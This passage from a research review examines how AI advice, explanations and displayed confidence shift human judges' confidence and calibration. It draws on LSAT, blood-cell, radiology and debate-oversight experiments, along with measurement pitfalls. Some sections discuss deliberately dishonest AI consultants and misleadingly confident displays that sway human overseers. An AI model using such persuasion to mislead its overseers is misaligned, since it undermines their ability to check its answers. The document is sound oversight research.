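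The first experiment cannot show by itself that ChatGPT caused the overestimate, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. The second experiment, with 452 people, had its own group without AI and offered participants money for judging their performance accurately. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern of results. According to Aalto University's article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. They would then usually have had only one answer to go on and few chances to notice a contradiction.

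On tests like this one, the people with the lowest scores usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The effect disappeared among people who used ChatGPT. Participants who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. This evidence suggests that an organisation could not avoid overconfident judges by choosing people who understand AI.

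In a review of this research, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) offers the explanation that people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce, and that with an AI even a weak performer produces something that looks good. This may be true of essays, but it fits the LSAT experiment less well. A multiple-choice answer looks the same whoever chooses it, so any impression of quality would have to come from reading ChatGPT's replies.

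*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), another experiment, with 704 people, did not find that AI changed self-assessment. Participants in five groups predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, they underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group that had an AI and no further help. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones; the average area under the type 2 ROC curve was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. This second comparison is weak because the area can be calculated only for people with at least one right and one wrong answer, which excluded about 300 of the 704.

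### What an explanation adds

When an AI explains its answer, either the answer or the explanation could change people's confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by revealing the answer first and the explanation afterward. In the first of three studies, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. The researchers told the students that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time.

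| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. The rise of 0.2 points is statistically significant (p = 0.010) but small. Cohen and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts, so confidence in the wrong ones may not have risen. However, slightly more than half of the verdicts were wrong at both stages, so confidence in the right ones would have had to rise by about 0.4 points for confidence in the wrong ones to stay the same.

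The design allows two other interpretations. No student answered three times without an explanation, so some of the rise may come from having more time to think. Also, each block of puzzles ended once a student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times, so disagreements made up a large share of the data. Students had reason to feel less sure when the AI's answer differed from theirs and surer when it matched, and these effects could have cancelled out when the AI's answer appeared.

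When the AI contradicted their initial answer, students switched to its answer 82 percent of the time if they had reported the lowest confidence and 36 percent of the time if they had reported the highest. An assistant will therefore tend to correct the mistakes people are unsure of and leave the confident ones in place, which raises mean confidence in wrong answers even if nobody becomes more confident.

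*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 301 participants. According to Koch's description, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Koch interprets this as readers taking length and fluency as signs of expertise. The participants were confident in the model's answer rather than in one they had worked out themselves, but the difference is small for a judge who knows nothing about the subject.

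Explanations don't always mislead. In their third study, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Students who saw only the model's answers were right 48.5 percent of the time, and those who also read its explanations were right 72.5 percent of the time. The explanations helped in both directions. Agreement with the model's right answers rose from 62.5 to 89.2 percent, and the share of its mistakes that students corrected rose from 27.5 to 47.5 percent. (The paper prints an identical test statistic for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, so one of them may be a slip, but further tests support the difference in accuracy.)

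The results differed in the second study, which gave visual puzzles to 100 other students. Those who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 38 percent for those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option. The overall differences were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is easier to check against a written argument than against a visual puzzle, where the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. The LSAT explanations also came from a newer model, which may have written better ones.

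The ease of checking could also explain why the LSAT result differs from that of the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, in which reading the AI's reasoning and labels made people worse at judging the sentences the AI got wrong. Readers can test an explanation of a logic question using only the question itself, but for a claim about the world they have to trust the AI's account of the evidence or look for more. Most questions that an overseer would need help with also depend on outside evidence.

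Even the students who did best on the LSAT questions left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected, which accounted for 21 of the 27.5 wrong verdicts per hundred in their group. They rated their trust in the AI at 4.45 out of 5, but the researchers did not record confidence in individual answers in either of the two larger studies. The published data therefore cannot rule out that AI assistance made people right more often on the LSAT questions but also surer of the mistakes that remained.

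### Confidence moves towards the AI's

An AI can also influence people's confidence by stating its own. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in three stages of 40 predictions each. They worked alone in the first and third stages. In the second, they worked with an AI that displayed its confidence. The AI advised some people, worked with others as an equal, and made the decisions for the rest, who supervised it. Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

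People's confidence in their own predictions shifted towards the AI's confidence, and the shift persisted after they stopped using the AI. Feedback reduced the shift. Li and colleagues explain the result as imitation. Earlier experiments found that when two people make decisions together, their confidence levels converge and stay closer afterwards, and people often apply social habits to computers without noticing.

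The third stage is better evidence for imitation than the second. In the second stage, if a reliable AI agrees with someone's prediction and reports 90 percent confidence, that person has a good reason to be surer too. In the third stage the AI is gone, so only the person's own ability can justify any added confidence they keep. Practice could have improved that ability, but it doesn't explain why their confidence would move towards the AI's level in particular.

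The effect on calibration depends on people's initial calibration. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time but reports 75 percent confidence is overconfident by 10 points. If they move five points towards the confidence the AI displays, their overconfidence grows to 15 points when the AI displays 90 percent and shrinks to 5 when it displays 60 percent. According to a summary in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), most participants in this experiment were overconfident to begin with, and working with the AI made their calibration worse.

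### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Three experiments tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence does not match its accuracy, and their conclusions seem to differ. One reports that miscalibrated displays harm people's decisions, another that people learn to correct for them, and the third that such a display can improve people's own calibration.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, half of which were right. They called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Accuracy rose by 20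 percentage points after calibrated suggestions and by 2 points after miscalibrated ones.

The paper reports people's reactions as odds, which convert into the following shares.

| Suggestion | People's first answer | Share whose final answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, low confidence | Right | 12% |
| Wrong, high confidence | Right | 32% |
| Right, high confidence | Wrong | 35% |
| Right, low confidence | Wrong | 86% |

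People were much more willing to follow a suggestion labeled high-confidence, whether or not it was right. But the experiment shows less about calibration than its terms suggest, because calibration is a property of a set of predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated AI gets some high-confidence answers wrong, and this study would classify each of those as miscalibrated. It calls a suggestion "calibrated" when the label matched whether the suggestion was correct, so people who paid attention to the labels were bound to do better on those suggestions. The two kinds of suggestion also came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone.

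Fregosi and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a four-point scale before and after each suggestion, but used these ratings only as part of a combined score for appropriate reliance. For example, someone who started with a wrong answer and got a wrong suggestion added to the score if their confidence fell. The score was 0.47 for calibrated suggestions and 0.25 for miscalibrated ones, but it mixes changes of answer with changes of confidence. The same ratings could be used to count how many people finished "totally confident" in an answer they had adopted because of a high-confidence label.

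People may learn to recognise a misleading display. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, together with an AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim. In each of 50 consecutive trials, participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time in every group.

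| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

The overconfident AI typically reported about 88 percent confidence when it was right and 50 percent when it was wrong. People at first believed 62 percent of its wrong answers, but only 19 percent by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44 percent of the people who saw it never did.

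Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. A person who sees the AI report confidence c believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w log(c/(1 − c)).

The number b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. The estimated starting values averaged 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so people at first read a reported 50 percent as about 65 percent and a reported 90 percent as about 89 percent. After each answer, b and w change in proportion to the difference between v and the actual outcome. People can correct for an overconfident AI just by lowering b, but to cope with a reversed one they have to make w negative, which goes against their initial belief that a confident adviser is more likely to be right.

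The conditions were favourable for learning. Participants got feedback on every answer, which overseers of real systems seldom get. The AI's confidence was also unusually informative, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97 percent of its answers correctly. Participants said only "correct" or "wrong", however, so the experiment shows how people interpret an AI's confidence but does not measure their own.

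*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* measured the calibration of 300 people without medical training. They judged the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They first made 100 judgements and learned the answer after each. They then made 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each, and finally made 180 without feedback or AI. A better Brier score in the last part gave participants a higher chance of winning a bonus.

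Everyone saw predictions from the same AI, which was about 94 percent accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were much too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them below 10 percent or above 90. The third saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

| Display | AI's own calibration term | People's calibration term, first part | People's calibration term, last part |
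|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062 | No clear change |
| Labels only | – | 0.067 | No clear change |

Only the badly calibrated, cautious display improved people's calibration. At the start, participants in every group gave extreme probabilities far too often. The published estimates imply that when people in the cautious-display group said 90 percent, the true probability was about 65 percent at the start and about 77 percent by the end. The published terms also imply that this group's Brier score improved from about 0.255, slightly worse than saying 50 percent every time, to about 0.22.

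The improvement came from a general drop in certainty. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, and no group's resolution improved reliably more than another's. A further analysis found no sign that people had learned which cells they should be more certain about. They seem to have picked up the AI's general level of confidence, as in the income experiment, which helped because they had been too certain and the AI was cautious.

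If certainty dropped generally, an organisation that accepts every verdict given with at least 90 percent confidence would accept fewer wrong ones. The drop would not help an organisation that sends the least confident 30 percent of verdicts to a reviewer, because lowering everyone's confidence in the same way leaves the order of the verdicts unchanged. For the same reason, selective accuracy at a fixed coverage would not improve, although ECE and the number of confident errors would.

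### Do the display experiments conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, and the same display could do well on one measure and badly on another. Fregosi and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers while the AI was giving advice. Li and Steyvers measured whether people could tell when the AI was right. The blood-cell experiment measured people's own calibration after the AI was removed.

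Researchers still disagree about how confident an AI should appear to people making decisions. Fregosi and colleagues recommend calibrated confidence, but acknowledge that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI appears more confident than it should be. People tend to give too little weight to good advice, and exaggerated confidence can compensate for this. But it also makes them more likely to follow bad advice, and could make them more confident in the resulting mistakes. Whether it improves accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is right, which was half the time in the logic puzzles.

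The effects of feedback also differed between experiments. In the income experiment, feedback reduced the drift of people's confidence towards the AI's. In the experiment with dots, it taught most people to interpret a miscalibrated AI's confidence. In the blood-cell experiment, people were still far too certain during 100 judgements with feedback, which fits earlier research cited in the paper that found feedback on outcomes ineffective for teaching calibration. The results may differ because learning to discount someone else's confidence requires only a new cut-off, whereas people can correct their own only by noticing how often they are wrong when they feel certain.

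None of the three experiments reports how confident people were in their wrong verdicts when the AI was advising them. An overseer would need to know this before choosing a display.

### Radiologists reading brain scans

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) does report such a figure for experienced doctors. Radiologists often inject a contrast medium before a brain scan because it makes some tumours light up, or "enhance". The researchers showed eleven consultant radiologists scans taken without contrast, asked whether the tumour would enhance, and checked their answers against a later scan with contrast. Each radiologist read 100 cases alone and then, within the same week, read them again with a model's prediction, rating their confidence from 1 to 10 each time.

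The paper's main calibration figure is the difference in accuracy between readings in the top quarter of confidence and those in the bottom quarter. This difference rose from 0.155 to 0.333 with support. However, it is an average over twelve "agents": the eleven radiologists and the model itself, which received the radiologists' opinions in the supported condition. The paper also gives the same supported value, 0.333 ± 0.116, for the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

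If the figure is correct, the model can't account for most of the rise, because it is only one of the twelve. Even if its gap had grown by 0.5, the radiologists' average gap would still have grown by about 0.15. Several other results cover only the radiologists.

| Radiologists only | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% |
| Mean confidence | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Mean confidence when right | 7.1 | 7.6 |
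| Mean confidence when wrong | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Rise in accuracy per point of confidence | 5.1 points | 10.5 points |

With assistance, the radiologists' accuracy rose and their confidence in wrong readings fell, which is the best of the four possible results. The fall was small but statistically significant (p < 0.05). Subtracting accuracy from average confidence would not have revealed the improvement. If a rating of 7 means 70 percent, the radiologists' average confidence was within about two points of their accuracy both with and without assistance. But with assistance, their confidence separated right readings from wrong ones better.

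The last row of the table comes from a line that the researchers fitted to accuracy at each confidence level. They regard a slope of 10 percentage points per confidence point as ideal, which assumes that a rating of 3 means a 30 percent chance of being right. But on a yes-or-no question, a doctor who thought an answer had only a 30 percent chance of being right would switch to the other one. The slope is still useful for comparing the two conditions, since the same people used the same scale in both, but its closeness to 10 does not show that the supported radiologists were well calibrated.

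The radiologists may have done better than lay people because they could form an opinion from the scan before considering the model's. Having their own opinion first makes disagreement with the model a useful warning and agreement a good reason to be surer. The radiologists also didn't defer to the model much. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its predictions, which were right 82 percent of the time.

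When the radiologists worked alone, their years of experience accounted for about half of the variation in their average confidence but had no significant relation to their accuracy. When they used the model, more experienced radiologists were both more confident and significantly more accurate. Eleven people are too few to establish these patterns, but the results for radiologists working alone suggest that seniority is a poor reason to exempt someone's confident readings from review.

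The order of the readings weakens the comparison. The radiologists always read the scans without the model first, because the researchers thought the radiologists might otherwise remember its predictions. By the second reading, they had the model's help but had also seen the same scans before. They averaged 46 seconds per case in the first reading and 31 in the second, and familiarity could explain part of that difference.

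The published averages also don't show what happened when the model was wrong, as it was in about 18 percent of cases, or roughly 190 of the 1,100 readings. A radiologist's wrong verdict could contradict a correct model or agree with a mistaken one. Suppose half of the wrong verdicts contradicted the model, with an average confidence of 5.0, and half agreed with it, with an average of 7.2. The overall average would be 6.1, as in the study, but the radiologists misled by the model would be more confident than they were when they made mistakes without it.

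Seeing the model's confidence would not have helped the radiologists spot its errors, because it was at the maximum of 10 for every wrong prediction and slightly lower on average for right ones. If doctors' confidence moves towards an AI's, as lay people's does, showing them the model's confidence could have made them surer of the cases it got wrong. Ruffle and colleagues could use their ratings to check whether the prediction alone had this effect, by comparing each radiologist's confidence in those cases before and after seeing it.

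## How study design changes the measured confidence

The radiologists rated their confidence from 1 to 10, while the debate judges at New York University divided 100 percent between two answers. Two people who feel equally sure of the same wrong verdict could therefore count as confidently wrong on one scale and hesitant on the other. Other design choices can change the number of confident errors even when people judge equally well, and some have a larger effect than the scale.

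### What the number on the scale means

The debate experiments measured confidence in different ways. Michael and colleagues used a scored probability, Khan and colleagues used a probability limited to 5 to 95 percent, Carro and colleagues used a rating from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), and Liu and colleagues used a seven-point scale.

A judge who is guessing between two answers should report 50 percent on a probability scale. On a scale that starts at "not at all confident", the same judge might reasonably enter 0. A rating of 30 would then mean that the judge feels more confident than when guessing, not that the judge sees a 30 percent chance of being right. If 0 means a guess and 100 means certainty, an experimenter could map the ratings evenly onto the range from 50 to 100 percent, which turns 30 into 65 percent.

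| Rating | Read as | Brier score if wrong | Brier score if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

How a study converts confidence ratings into probabilities can reverse its conclusion. Suppose judges are right 60 percent of the time both before and after talking to an AI, but their ratings rise from 30 to 60 out of 100 on every verdict. If the experimenter reads the ratings as probabilities, the Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24. If the experimenter maps them onto the range from 50 to 100 percent, the score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28. The mapping also changes which ratings meet a confidence threshold, since a rating of 80 then means 90 percent.

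Neither reading is correct for everyone, because people may use the same words differently. The simplest remedy is to tell judges that 50 means a coin toss. If the data already exist, the experimenter can use only measures that depend on the order of the ratings, or measure how often verdicts with each rating are right on a separate set of questions.

Capping reported confidence at 95 percent hides some overconfidence. People who would say 99 percent and are right 94 percent of the time look five percentage points overconfident on an uncapped scale, but only one on the capped scale. Ratings on a seven-point scale can't be given a Brier score unless they are tied to probabilities, which payments can do. In the two-turn debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the strongest rating initially paid off only for judges who were at least 70 percent sure.

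### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe, but the financial incentive may be very small. In the blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, participants could win a $4 bonus, and their chance of winning was one minus their average Brier score in the final part. Someone who was 70 percent sure of every answer would have a 79 percent chance of winning if they reported 70 percent, and a 75 percent chance if they reported 90 percent. Exaggerating would cost them 16 cents on average, in a session that typically lasted 48 minutes.

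This payment did not clearly reduce overconfidence. It applied only to the final part, and in two of the three groups calibration was no better there than in the unpaid first part. The comparison is imperfect because participants learned the right answer after each judgement in the first part but not in the last.

Training has also had mixed results. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes an app that shows users a score after each prediction, and argues that standard scoring rules need significant changes because the scores must be easy to understand and learn from. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested a modified log score of this kind in two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. Some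 learned only whether they were right, while others also saw their score after each answer and their overall over- or underconfidence after each block. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

Other training studies have had more success. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's own performance reduced their overconfidence. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, report a modest reduction after less than 30 minutes of training, among 153 business students who forecast American football results over 11 weeks. They describe the study as exploratory, and it relied on statistical matching of students. The two larger experiments give more reason for doubt, so researchers should check whether trained judges are calibrated.

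Feedback during the main experiment creates another difficulty, because people using a debate system in practice may not receive it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, but they showed judges the right answer after every session to help them become as effective as possible. Experimenters who want to know how confident real overseers would be can give feedback during training and withhold it afterwards, as Khan and colleagues did.

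### Asking before the help arrives

Collecting a confidence rating before the judge receives AI help provides a baseline, but it may also change how the judge reacts to the help. Lyon, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, asked 22 philosophy students and staff to estimate 30 quantities, such as the year a philosopher was born. Participants gave a range for each quantity and the probability that it contained the true value. They then received someone else's ranges and stated their confidence in them. On average, they were overconfident by 24 percentage points about their own ranges and by 9 about the other person's.

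The researchers made everyone answer first because earlier experiments had found that people who evaluate an answer can be more overconfident than the person who produced it. This may be because producing an answer involves considering alternatives. If answering first also reduces overconfidence in AI-assisted judges, a study that asks for an initial verdict will underestimate how often people make confident errors when they go straight to the AI's answer.

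Lyon and colleagues could not directly test whether giving an initial rating affects final confidence, because everyone in their experiment gave one. The effect may be small in debate experiments, where judges see both possible answers from the start. In the earlier experiments, evaluators were no longer more overconfident once everyone had considered the same fixed set of alternatives. An experimenter can measure the effect by asking a random half of the judges for an initial rating and comparing the two halves' final confidence.

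### Hard questions and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, report that on two-answer questions, overconfidence usually gives way to underconfidence when people get about 75 percent of the answers right. Oversight experiments often use harder questions than that, so judges are likely to be somewhat overconfident with or without an AI.

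Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994) that random error in people's responses can by itself produce apparent overconfidence. They reanalysed three studies and found that the same data showed overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on the method of analysis. They also reproduced both patterns with a model in which people's underlying judgements are accurate but their reports contain random error.

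The same judges can look overconfident or underconfident, depending on whether their answers are grouped by reported confidence or by the actual chance of being right. Suppose judges answer 200 questions, with a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 100 easier questions and a 60 percent chance on each of 100 harder ones. They know which are which, but one time in five they report the other number by mistake. They therefore say "90 percent" on 80 easier questions, of which they get 72 right, and on 20 harder ones, of which they get 12 right. Only 84 percent of these 100 answers are right, so the judges look overconfident. But their average reported confidence on all the easier questions is also 84 percent, below their 90 percent chance of being right, so an experimenter who looks only at those questions may conclude that they were underconfident.

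The same slips also create a hard-easy effect. The judges slip equally often in every row of the table, and only the mix of questions changes.

| Share of easier questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Share right at "90 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 69.6% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 84% |
| 80% | 84% | 80.4% | 88% |

The judges look overconfident on the hard set and underconfident on the easy one because slips can only move beliefs at either end of the scale toward the middle. In the middle row, they make 8 confident errors per hundred verdicts at a 90 percent threshold, compared with 5 if they never slipped.

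Whatever causes the extra errors, they harm anyone who acts on these verdicts. But the cause matters to a researcher who wants to show that an assistant distorts people's beliefs, because an assistant could also increase confident errors just by making people's reports more erratic.

### How much of the overconfidence is real?

Psychologists disagree about how much overconfidence remains once they allow for response error. Juslin and colleagues found that a model of calibrated judgement plus modest response error closely fitted almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. In their data, overconfidence fell by about six points for each ten-point gain in accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and a statistical artefact, the fall was two points and no longer clearly different from zero.

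Chance errors in measured accuracy also distort measured overconfidence, because overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. Suppose every group of judges has a true accuracy and a mean confidence that are both 75 percent. A group that happens to get 70 percent right will look five points overconfident, and one that happens to get 80 percent right will look five points underconfident. A finding that the least accurate judges are the most overconfident may therefore be partly due to chance. Experimenters can avoid this by measuring accuracy on half the questions and overconfidence on the other half.

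Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for separating systematic bias from random response error, applied it to a new study and found clear overconfidence beyond what error alone would produce. Response error is therefore a reason to test for bias, but we can't assume it explains all overconfidence.

The way researchers choose questions also affects measured overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from questions that researchers had picked with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. People's average confidence was 73 percent on both kinds, but they were right on 64 percent of the picked questions and 72 percent of the random ones, which made them overconfident by nine points and one point respectively. The difference shrank but did not disappear when Juslin and colleagues compared hard picked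 and random sets with the same accuracy. Question writers seem to favour questions on which a usually sensible inference gives the wrong answer.

In their debate study, Michael and colleagues deliberately used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that people with unlimited time got right. Such questions are a good test of whether experts can correct a misleading first impression, and both protocols face the same difficulty. But the amount of overconfidence on these questions may be a poor guide to the amount on ordinary ones.

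### Comparing conditions that differ in accuracy

When an assistant helps, the questions become easier for the judge. The hard-easy effect alone should then reduce overconfidence, and an experimenter may mistakenly credit the assistant with teaching people when to doubt themselves. The random question sets collected by Juslin and colleagues suggest that overconfidence falls by about five points for each ten-point rise in accuracy. Those sets contained general knowledge questions, so this figure can only indicate the likely size of the effect.

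| Comparison | Change in accuracy | Expected change in overconfidence | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar technologies, before and after debate | +16 | −9 | −7 |
| Unfamiliar technologies, before and after consultancy | −2.5 | +1 | +19 |
| Exam questions, alone and with a chatbot | +18 | −10 | +8 |

The first two rows come from Carro and colleagues and the third from Bowman and colleagues. After debate, overconfidence fell no more than the benchmark predicts for questions that had simply become easier. After consultancy, it rose far more than we would expect from the small drop in accuracy. On the exam questions, overconfidence rose even though accuracy improved. The hard-easy effect can't explain this, since overconfidence usually falls as accuracy improves, but the result comes from only four people, and the questions had four options instead of two.

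An experimenter can build a better benchmark from the study's own data by asking some judges for the same rating twice. The blood-cell experiment repeated 40 images in its final part to see how consistent people were. The spread between the two ratings gives an estimate of response error. The experimenter can then simulate calibrated judges who make errors of that size and have each condition's accuracy. If the real judges are more overconfident than the simulated ones, response error does not fully explain their overconfidence. However, judges may remember and repeat their first rating, which would make the error look too small.

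Comparing the conditions only on questions where their accuracy happens to match is riskier. On some of these questions, accuracy will match because the assisted group was unlucky or the unassisted group was lucky, which reintroduces the artefact described above. A separate group of judges should sort the questions by difficulty.

### How often the assistant is wrong

The number of confident errors also depends on how many wrong answers the experimenter lets the assistant give. For example, a judge might accept 60 percent of the assistant's right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, each with exactly 90 percent confidence, and be less sure of every other verdict.

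| Assistant wrong in | Confident right verdicts per hundred | Confident errors per hundred | Error rate among confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 30 | 15 | 33% |
| 10% of cases | 54 | 3 | 5% |

The judge behaves identically in both rows, but makes five times as many confident errors with the less reliable assistant. The judge also looks 23 points overconfident in one experiment and five points underconfident in the other. Only the share of wrong answers that the judge confidently accepts, 30 percent, stays the same. Readers can estimate the number of confident errors at any assistant error rate if a study reports both this share and the share of right answers that the judge confidently rejects.

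In published results on human consultancy, judges were wrong in 26 percent of all sessions and in 40 percent of those with a dishonest consultant. If consultants were dishonest in half the sessions, judges must have been wrong in about 12 percent of the honest ones. If consultants were dishonest in only 10 percent of sessions and judges behaved the same way, they would be wrong in about 15 percent overall. This is a rough estimate of how much the share of dishonest sessions matters, and it covers errors of any confidence.

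Real judges would probably behave differently from judges in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, because they would trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. As Recchia and colleagues point out, using right and wrong advice equally often gives experimenters equal statistical power for both, but a model may argue badly for a wrong answer it has been told to defend. Recalculating the error count for a different error rate doesn't correct for the change in trust or the weak arguments.

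### Errors in the answer key

If 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, even a judge who is always right and always certain will be scored as making 5 confident errors per hundred verdicts, and no improvement in oversight could remove them.

Michael and colleagues estimated how much flaws in their answer key limited the accuracy they could measure. After each session, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the official answer was correct. They rated it completely arguable in 10 percent of cases and likely or definitely wrong in another 3 percent. The researchers counted the arguable cases as half wrong and put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent. They note that the true maximum may be higher, because people could sometimes guess the intended answer even when they thought it was wrong.

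Errors in the answer key affect the study's evidence of overconfidence. In human debates, judges who were at least 95 percent confident were wrong 12 percent of the time according to the key. If the key accounted for 7.5 percentage points of that, the remaining 4.5 would be within the 5 percent that calibrated judges could produce. But ambiguous questions probably make many judges hesitate, so such questions should be rarer among confident verdicts. When the researchers read the 24 mistakes, they blamed a bad question for only three. If half of the 154 verdicts were that confident, about nine of those were wrong. If the nine included all three bad questions, removing them would lower the error rate from 12 to about 8 percent, which is still above 5 percent but not clearly so with this many verdicts.

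The researchers asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so a calibrated judge should have allowed for mistakes in the answer key. A judge who was certain about the story and ignored that possibility was still overconfident about which answer had been marked.

Errors in the answer key distort comparisons between groups that are confident at different rates. If 5 percent of the key's answers are wrong and every confident verdict is actually correct, judges who are confident on 20 of 100 questions will appear to make 1 confident error, and judges who are confident on 80 will appear to make 4. An assistant that raised well-founded confidence from 20 questions to 80 would therefore seem to quadruple confident errors.

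Rechecking only the apparent errors would bias the count of confident errors downward, because a faulty answer key can also make a confident mistake look right. A specialist should recheck all the apparent confident errors and a random sample of the other confident verdicts, without knowing which is which.

### Many verdicts from few people

A study can have hundreds of verdicts but only a few dozen judges, and some judges report near-certainty much more often than others. In the blood-cell experiment, some participants spread their answers almost evenly across the scale, while others repeatedly chose from a few very high or very low probabilities. Judges who favor these extremes can account for most of a study's confident errors.

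Suppose 20 judges give 20 verdicts each, and each judge is wrong a quarter of the time. Five of them always claim certainty, and the rest never claim more than 85 percent confidence. The experimenter randomly assigns ten judges to each of two protocols, and four of the five certain judges end up in the same group. That group makes 20 confident errors and the other makes 5. A test that treats all 400 verdicts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003, although the protocols had no effect. Random assignment would split the certain judges at least this unevenly about 30 percent of the time.

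Questions cause the same problem, since one misleading question can make many people confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges but only four detective stories, which varied greatly in difficulty. Adding more judges would have made the results for those stories more precise but revealed little about other stories. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume independent sessions, even though some sessions shared a story or a question and the mix of participants differed between settings. They ran further checks to see whether this affected their results.

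Resampling can take both sources of variation into account. The experimenter

- draws a new set of judges at random from the original ones, allowing repeats
- draws a new set of questions in the same way
- collects the verdicts that those judges gave on those questions, counting a verdict several times if its judge or question came up repeatedly
- recalculates the difference in confident errors between the protocols

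After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences gives an approximate margin of error. Resampling individual verdicts instead would usually make the margin too narrow. Resampling cannot make up for having very few questions, because four stories are too few to estimate how much stories vary in general. An alternative is a statistical model with separate terms for each judge and each question. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* uses such models.

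None of these methods protects against choosing the confidence threshold after seeing the results. Suppose an experimenter tries five thresholds, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23 percent. The tests overlap, so the chance is lower, but it is still above 5 percent. This is another reason to fix in advance both the threshold and the method for converting ratings into probabilities.

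The plan should also state whether a verdict exactly at the threshold counts as confident. People often round their confidence to multiples of 5 or 10, so many verdicts may have a confidence of exactly 90 percent. In the constructed data, the assisted judges make 16 confident errors if the rule is "at least 90 percent" and none if it is "above 90 percent".
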